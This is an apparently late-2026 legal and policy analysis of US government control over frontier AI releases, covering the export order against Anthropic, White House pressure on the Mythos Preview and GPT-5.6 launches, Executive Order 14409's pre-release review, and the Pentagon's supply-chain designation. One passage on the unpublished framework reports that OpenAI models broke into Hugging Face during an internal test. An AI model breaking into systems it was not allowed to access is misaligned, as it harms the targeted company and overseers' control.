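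The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs probably only slightly limits the use of the Act to restrict foreign access to AI models. A tariff is a tax on imports, whereas forbidding a company to deal with certain foreigners is a normal use of sanctions. Judges might still want clearer authority from Congress before letting a President use the Act to keep a general-purpose AI model from everyone abroad.

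### How far a court can review an export order

People who challenge a federal agency's decision in court usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court overturn the decision if the agency misread the law, ignored the evidence or failed to explain its reasoning. Congress exempted export controls from almost all of this review in a section of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024). The section also exempts the Commerce Department from the Act's general rules on public notice and comment, but not from the separate requirement in section 4817.

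A challenger can still argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but the D.C. Circuit set a very high bar for such claims in two decisions in July 2022. Commerce must have plainly exceeded its authority and broken a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory", so an ordinary legal mistake is not enough.

The *Changji Esquel* case shows how much discretion this leaves Commerce. The department had put a Xinjiang spinning mill on its list of restricted foreign companies over alleged forced labour. The mill argued that the Act's provision on the list mentioned weapons, terrorism, military programmes and critical infrastructure, but not human rights. Judge Katsas answered that another provision lets Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the Act, unless some law prohibits it. The court also deferred to the executive on national security and foreign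 affairs, and it refused to examine whether Commerce had enough evidence.

These rulings would make some of the best objections to the Anthropic order hard to use. The order's worldwide reach is hard to reconcile with section 744.22, but that section is a regulation, and Katsas doubted that a department's breach of its own regulations could ever make an action *ultra vires*. Objections based on the 2016 rule and the cloud opinions have the same weakness. A judge would also not consider whether Amazon's findings showed a serious danger, because that is a question of fact.

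Objections based on section 4817 would have a better chance, because Congress wrote it. The requirement to identify a technology first, with public comment, is fairly specific. The ban on controlling informational materials has the mandatory wording that the court looks for, but it is unclear whether an AI model is informational material. The government would also rely on the "any other action" provision. A challenge to the order under the Act would more likely have failed than succeeded, even though the order's legal basis was poor. A constitutional claim, such as one based on the encryption cases, would not face the same test.

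### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, brought the case that raised these questions. It makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on a platform built on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion sued on June 23, 2026, in federal court in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit's two decisions are binding. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the filing came less than two weeks after the shutdown.

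Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block its enforcement in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind while AI is advancing so quickly may never catch up. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. When reporters asked about the case, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with the company to resolve the matter.

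Legion alleged that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act has to overcome the exemption for export controls. Lutnick did not cite IEEPA, but section 4817 incorporates that law's exception for informational materials, and Legion's complaint argued that the exception applied.

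Commerce withdrew the last of the controls on June 30, a week after Legion sued. That gave the government a good argument that the case was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to stop. Legion could reply that a defendant who stops voluntarily but remains free to start again should not escape a ruling, and Lutnick had expressly kept the option of restoring the licence requirement. No court is known to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

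## Releases restricted at the White House's request: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Legion had a signed letter to challenge, but in two other cases in 2026 the White House got a company to hold back a model without issuing any public order. In April it objected to Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview, and in June it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Officials may try to persuade a company to wait, but if releasing a model counts as speech, the First Amendment forbids them from using threats to make it wait.

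### The objection to wider access to Mythos Preview

In late April, about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more. An administration official confirmed on April 29 that the White House opposed the plan (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

Officials had two reasons, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One was the risk of misuse; a few outsiders in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The other was Anthropic's limited computing power, since new users might slow the model down for existing ones, including the NSA. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that Sacks and other officials thought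 Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and would have to wait for more from its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing the additional organisations with the government.

The security reason is the better one, since each new organisation with access gives an intruder another way to reach the model. The computing reason has little to do with keeping the model from attackers. A government agency that wants priority on a company's servers can negotiate for it in a contract, like any other customer. Using the White House's influence to keep other customers out is harder to justify, especially when they want the model to defend their own systems.

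On June 2 Anthropic extended access to about 150 new organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). That total was well above the 120 that officials had opposed. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close work with the US government and others, and that each new organisation had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's announcement did not mention the officials' objection, so it is unclear what changed their minds.

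The dispute therefore seems to have delayed wider access by about five weeks. Power, water and healthcare organisations, which Anthropic said were not well represented in the first group, were among those that had to wait. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* had described the April request as the US government "finally regulating AI model deployment — sort of".

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

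OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, starting before the June 12 order against Anthropic. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

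OpenAI announced GPT‑5.6 two days later, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The model came in three versions, with Sol the most powerful and Terra and Luna cheaper. The company said it was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that their participation had been "shared with the government". It had agreed because it saw this as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". But it objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people including users, developers and cyber defenders. On social media, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch.

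About 20 companies got access at first. OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The government probably approved each customer in OpenAI's preview. Altman told staff that it would be "approving access customer by customer", the Miami Herald reports, and *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) also describes the customers as approved by the administration. OpenAI's phrase "shared with the government" could mean only that it sent officials a list, but Altman's message is probably the better guide because he was explaining how the preview would work. OpenAI did not name the companies.

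OpenAI's own tests gave officials some reason for caution. On one test of exploit-writing, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. When OpenAI tried Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The case for holding back Terra was weaker. OpenAI described Terra's general performance as competitive with the older GPT-5.5, but also said all three versions improved strongly on a second exploit test when given more time to reason.

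The restriction lasted 13 days. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that it would launch all three versions publicly on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

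### The July reports on who receives new models

On July 17 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest frontier models (ChinaTechNews' version, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). That week the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for the government and companies to find and fix software flaws. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. Company programmes such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, would then need explicit government approval for their partners.

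The White House again said that it did not approve releases and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argues that if developers do need approval for their partner lists, the government has gained "de facto distribution authority" without legislation.

Both accounts could be true. No statute required OpenAI to get permission, and Trump's June 2 executive order says its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but a company can still choose to wait for officials' approval. The claims about Gold Eagle are less certain because they come from anonymous sources and mostly concern future releases. Anthropic was still offering vetted professionals access to its newer models in October, so company programmes still existed, but that does not show who made the final decision about their members.

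### When a request becomes a threat

The Supreme Court considered this kind of informal pressure in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission, which could not ban or seize anything, sent a wholesale distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 notices listing "objectionable" publications, including the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*. The notices asked for cooperation and usually reminded Silverstein that the commission could recommend prosecution. A police officer would then visit to ask what Silverstein had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders and collected unsold copies from shops.

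The state argued that it was only giving advice. Justice Brennan agreed that Silverstein, the distributor, would have broken no law by ignoring the notices, but found that its compliance was not voluntary. "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats," he wrote. The Court treated the notices as a prior restraint, imposed without a hearing beforehand or judicial review afterwards. Justice Harlan, the only dissenter, thought a substantial business with lawyers could refuse and defend itself in court, and OpenAI fits that description much better than a book wholesaler does.

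Brennan allowed private talks in which law enforcement officers genuinely help a distributor obey a valid law. That exception fits the GPT-5.6 talks poorly because no law clearly restricted the launch.

The Court applied the same rule in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the NRA, the gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), the Court unanimously held that she was free to criticise the NRA but could not threaten enforcement to suppress its advocacy.

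Under *Vullo*, officials violate the First Amendment if a reasonable person would understand their conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The threat does not have to be explicit. The Court considered four factors that lower courts had been using, none of which is decisive alone.

| Factor | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.6, June |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Officials said they disagreed with the plan | Officials asked for a limited launch and approved customers individually |
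| Power over the company | The government was a customer, and the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court | Commerce had just used export controls against a competitor |
| How the company understood it | Anthropic described "collaborative conversations" | OpenAI complied but objected in public |
| Mention of consequences | None reported | None reported |

The April objection looks more like persuasion. Anthropic had some reason to fear the administration, which had once considered ordering the company's products removed from all government systems. But by late April the White House was looking for ways to bring Anthropic back into government work, and the company soon expanded access beyond its original plan. To find coercion, a court would need evidence that someone had tied the two issues together, for example by making the return to government work depend on Anthropic's dropping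 the 70 organisations.

The GPT-5.6 request comes closer to coercion because of its timing. OpenAI announced the limited launch two weeks after the June 12 order forced Anthropic's models offline, and Lutnick, who signed that order, spoke to Altman between the two events. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the use of export controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". Kessler's remark to Congress about his bureau's "tools" came after GPT-5.6 launched, but a developer facing the next request could cite it.

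There is also evidence that OpenAI cooperated willingly. It was working with officials before June 12, and one reason it gave for a phased release was its own uncertainty about how people might use the model. Wanting to stay on good terms with a regulator does not by itself prove coercion. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that AI companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps", and companies in many industries cooperate for that reason.

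A lawsuit over GPT-5.6 might survive an early motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The Supreme Court considered *Vullo* at that stage (The Regulatory Review, *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case*, 2024). To win, the plaintiff would need evidence of what officials told OpenAI about the consequences of refusing. The NRA never got that far because an appeals court dismissed its suit in 2025, ruling that Vullo had qualified immunity (encyclopedia entry, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clear.

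The government would have another defence even if it had threatened OpenAI. *Vullo* protects speech, and courts have not decided whether releasing a model is speech. Officials could also say they were worried about what GPT-5.6 might do to computer systems, not about the opinions it expressed. An AI company would have a much stronger case against pressure over its chatbot's political answers. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025), two First Amendment experts said *Vullo* put AI companies on solid legal footing against such pressure.

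### Who could sue

To have standing to sue, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury, or face one soon, that is traceable to the defendant and that a ruling could remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that none of them had standing to seek an injunction, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, so the users could not show that officials had caused the removals they complained about or would cause more. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that the ruling made "backdoor censorship" much harder to challenge.

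*Murthy* would be a much smaller obstacle to a suit by OpenAI, which could challenge a restriction on its own product. But the company had little reason to sue, because it wanted a general release within weeks, would need officials' cooperation for later models, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

A customer left off the list would have more reason to sue and, for GPT-5.6, better evidence than the users in *Murthy* had. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited access at the government's request, and Altman said it had planned an open launch. In *Bantam Books*, publishers could sue over notices sent only to their distributor, because the notices had hurt sales of their books and were meant to stop the books circulating. The Court added that a distributor who loses only a few titles may not have enough at stake to sue. An organisation that had to wait for Mythos Preview would find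 it harder to show that the White House caused the wait, because Anthropic was already restricting access for its own reasons.

A court was still unlikely to rule within 13 days, and after July 9 there was no restriction left to lift. Judges sometimes hear a dispute that ended too quickly to litigate if the same plaintiff is likely to face it again. A customer could cite the July reports to argue that this is likely, although the White House's denials would weaken that argument.

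### Arguments for and against informal requests

Because an informal request is fast, officials could act on GPT-5.6 before its launch, while the review process under the June executive order was still unfinished. They can also discuss classified tests or unpatched flaws with a developer in private, whereas attackers might learn where to look from a public hearing. A request is also easy to adjust. OpenAI expected to give more companies access within a week, and nobody had to repeal a rule before the general release. The GPT-5.6 request only made most customers wait for a new model, while the Anthropic order took away models that customers were already using. If officials had a serious concern that further testing could resolve, a 13-day delay was a fairly small burden.

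The main objection is that nobody outside the talks can tell whether the concern was serious. Developers cannot test a model against a label like "Mythos-like", and no public rule determined which customers qualified. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* reports complaints from technology executives that the process was opaque and unpredictable. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, described it as "No law. No process. No oversight." The later framework did not fix this for outsiders because the White House planned to show it only to a select group of companies, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

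Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access before an election, or hold back a model while a competitor backed by the president's family released its own. It does not cite a case of either. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts.

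The process favours large, established companies, even if no one has bad intent. OpenAI could brief officials for a month, have its chief executive speak with the commerce secretary and keep engineers in Washington. A small developer might not be able to do any of that. The 20 or so approved customers also had up to 13 days with GPT-5.6 before their competitors could use it. A company that officials kept off the list had no decision to appeal, and might never learn that officials had considered it.

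## Pre-release government review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about five weeks after the White House objected to wider access to Mythos Preview. The order created a written process for this kind of intervention, inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before other organisations get them. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. Officials finished the detailed rules by August but have not published them.

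### From a classified test to trusted partners

Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in hacking and cyber defence, and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

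The test depends on what a model can do, not on its size, which makes sense after Mythos Preview. Keeping the test questions secret also makes sense, because developers could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. But the threshold is secret too, so developers cannot check their own models against it. The order instead lets them ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.

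The NSA is an obvious choice to judge hacking ability because it does so much hacking. That work also gives it an interest in unfixed software flaws. The Windows exploit used in WannaCry, for example, belonged to the NSA before it leaked. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of one of the pending bills on frontier models, argued that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

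Once the NSA has designated a model, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Developers can also work with officials to select trusted partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A separate clause directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

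The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no limit on how long they may have exclusive access to a model. It also provides no way for an organisation that is not chosen to object.

### When the 30 days end

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to "release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reads the order this way and suggests critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, wrote that the government would get up to 30 days to assess models "before they are released", and Forlini described the period similarly.

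The government gets the model first, then the partners, then the public, and the order sets no time limit on the partners' stage. A developer that plans a public launch for day 31 may therefore have to delay it. GPT-5.6 was released in roughly this sequence before the framework existed.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The finished framework may have changed the timing, since Axios describes a "30-day pre-release government review period", but confirming this would require the framework's text.

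### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order, which covers flaws found by AI models, directed the Treasury secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning so that organisations do not interfere with each other, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the patches. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle in mid-July.

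This is probably the part of the order most likely to help a hospital or a water company. By spring 2026, AI models were finding software flaws faster than maintainers could patch them.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could attract attackers. A store of unpatched flaws would be especially valuable to them. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit that has sued for records on the programme, told a court that Gold Eagle depended on legal protections due to expire on September 30. The nonprofit probably meant the law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Congress was still debating the issue at the time.

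Section 2(d) does not give Gold Eagle the control over access to new models that CNBC's sources described in July. Under section 3, the developer and the government are supposed to choose partners together.

### What section 3(c) rules out

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models.

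Section 3(c) establishes only that section 3 does not create a power to license models. It does not forbid officials to use powers they already have. Section 5 preserves any authority the law gives to an agency, including Commerce's authority over exports. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used that authority against Anthropic without breaching section 3(c).

A developer could not enforce the clause in court, because section 5 also says that the order creates no rights against the government. An NSA designation would be hard to challenge too, because courts generally review an agency's decision only if it has legal consequences, and a designation formally has none.

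The president also gave up little power in Section 3(c), because a licensing system would have required a statute and the order does not invoke one. According to an article in Just Security, courts would probably block any attempt to impose licensing without statutory authority, and would do so quickly.

### The 2023 order and the Defense Production Act

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, did use a statute to compel AI developers. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report its plans, its protections for the model's weights and its safety test results. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

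Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so protecting power grids from an AI threat could qualify.

Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand reports, records and testimony needed to administer it. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Officials have mostly used this power to survey manufacturers and their suppliers. Whether it also covers continuing reports on a new technology is debatable, and no court ruled on this before Trump revoked the order. The conservative Americans for Prosperity Foundation called AI "a reality, not an emergency" when it sued in January 2024 for records explaining why Biden had used emergency powers (Americans for Prosperity,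 *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach*, 2024).

The Act's best-known power, in Title I, lets the government put defence orders ahead of a company's other business. Officials could try to make a developer serve the NSA or a water utility before its commercial customers. This might indirectly delay a public launch if computing capacity were short. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities.

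None of this lets the government keep a product off the market because it is dangerous. The president can use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. Officials' worry about AI models is the opposite of scarcity, that too many people could use them. The Act also lets the president block foreign takeovers of US companies, but that power over ownership does not extend to a developer's model releases.

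| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a published amount of training computation | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities |
| What developers do | Report plans, security measures and test results | Offer the model itself for testing, if they choose |
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Power to delay a release | None | None in the order |

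On paper, the 2026 order is weaker than the 2023 order. The Center for American Progress nevertheless calls the 2023 requirements small in comparison with the Trump administration's programme, because it also counts what officials did to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Government testing before release also predated the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to a letter that month from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The June order added the NSA's role, the classified threshold and the joint choice of partners.

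### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources said some smaller companies attended, but Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

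Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people who attended or heard about these briefings. Axios' sources said it covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This is vaguer than the order, which provided for a threshold based on a test of cyber capabilities. The classified benchmark may be more precise, but most developers cannot see that either.

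Reviewers keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which avoids spending time on early versions but leaves less time to fix a serious problem before launch.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If so, the rule would cover a risk the order does not mention, which comes from a company's own use of a powerful model before release. In July, for example, OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. But "employees" could also mean government employees, since the order tells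 officials to guard against insiders misusing models the government receives.

The administration has not fully explained why it is keeping the framework private. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and it does not require the framework to be published. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," a White House official told Axios. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that nobody outside the process, including US allies, knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

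In September, more than two dozen groups, including the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the review's standards, requirements and structure. Their letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. This distinction seems reasonable, because an attacker might benefit from knowing the test questions but would gain little from knowing which agency runs the review or how a company can dispute a finding.

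The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30 the government refused to release anything more, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

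According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government's index of the withheld documents lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. They include a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged communications within the government.

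Two of these claims look open to challenge. The official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified, though officials may have classified it or parts of it since. The exemption for internal communications usually protects advice given before a decision, and the White House has said the framework was complete. The White House had also shown the contents to several companies. A judge might still accept the claims after reading the document in private.

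The best-documented government reviews came before the framework was finished. Officials had tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June shutdown, and GPT-5.6 before its general release. On July 21 Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of launch, according to Forlini. The administration has published no list of the models reviewed under the framework since August, so outsiders cannot tell how often these reviews have changed or delayed a release. Semafor reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If that is right, the earlier reviews are a fair guide to how the framework operates.

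The administration added a separate set of promises on September 29, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. Duball describes the plan as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

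The commitments had no dates until December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company then agreed to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. The companies are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They concern how a company manages its own risks, so they do not replace the government's review of a model before release. The government had not published the framework by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, and was still withholding it at the end of that month.

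### Open-weight developers

The order does not mention open-weight models. The framework exempts them, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios' sources added that the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

Exempting open-weight models is backwards from a security point of view, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model after release but cannot withdraw published weights. The exemption also excludes from review the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worry officials in Washington.

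One practical argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American process would have little influence over a Chinese developer. Another is that open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, so officials would usually have seen a closed model with similar abilities first. That would help them prepare, but they would still not know how easily users could remove the safeguards from a particular open-weight model.

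American open-weight developers have mixed feelings about being left out. They avoid a 30-day wait and the risk of losing control of their weights, but Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". They also did not know whether they could submit a model. The White House could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the definition of a covered model.

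Smaller developers of closed models have a similar complaint. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the largest companies benefit because they have read the rules. Most small developers probably fall below the threshold for now, which limits the immediate harm. But a company planning its first frontier model has to raise money and set a launch date without knowing what the government will ask for.

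### Whether it is licensing in practice

Under a licensing system, releasing a product without permission is unlawful. The order does not make it unlawful to release a model without a review. The administration has consistently said that no permission is needed, and as a matter of law it is right.

Critics on both the left and the right say the review amounts to licensing in practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more burdensome than Biden's approach. The Center for American Progress, in an article also written by Conner, makes the same charge, citing the June order against Anthropic and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 that followed.

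Those events are good evidence that developers have reason to wait for officials' approval, but weaker evidence about the framework, which was not finished at the time. Anthropic had also let the government test Fable 5 before launch, so Commerce was not punishing it for refusing a review. By the administration's account, the company had refused to fix or withdraw a model that officials considered dangerous.

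The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines a review. The risk comes from the government's other powers, mainly another "is informed" letter from Commerce. Such a letter would have a doubtful legal basis for a hosted model, but the developer would lose customers while a court considered the question. In an August letter, five Democratic senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) asked what legal authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model and raise the prospect of export controls, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal.

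Taking part probably lowers the risk, because officials can raise a problem before launch, when it is easier to fix, but it does not remove the risk, as Anthropic found. A large company with a closed model would therefore find the review hard to refuse, and "licensing in practice" fairly describes its position. The description fits other developers poorly. Open-weight models are exempt, and Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer because they know too little about the process. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss dangers if major developers decline to join, the criteria cover too few models or the time allowed is too short.

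## The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began removing its Claude models from military systems. The designation limits who can use Claude for government work but does not stop Anthropic from releasing models to the public. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had acted lawfully. No court is known to have ruled on the lawfulness of the June export order, so these rulings are the best evidence so far of how closely judges will examine a claim that an AI developer endangers national security.

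### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 their terms of use allowed work as sensitive as offensive cyber operations but prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute over those limits developed.

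In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

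On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would bar a military supplier from using Claude even for work unrelated to its military contracts. On March 3 Hegseth made formal determinations under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged both determinations six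 days later.

### Two statutes and two courts

Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, after worrying in 2010 that foreign-made components could carry malicious code into military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
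| Conduct feared | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To congressional committees, explaining the risk and the alternatives considered | To the supplier before the decision, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
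| Court | A federal district court, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

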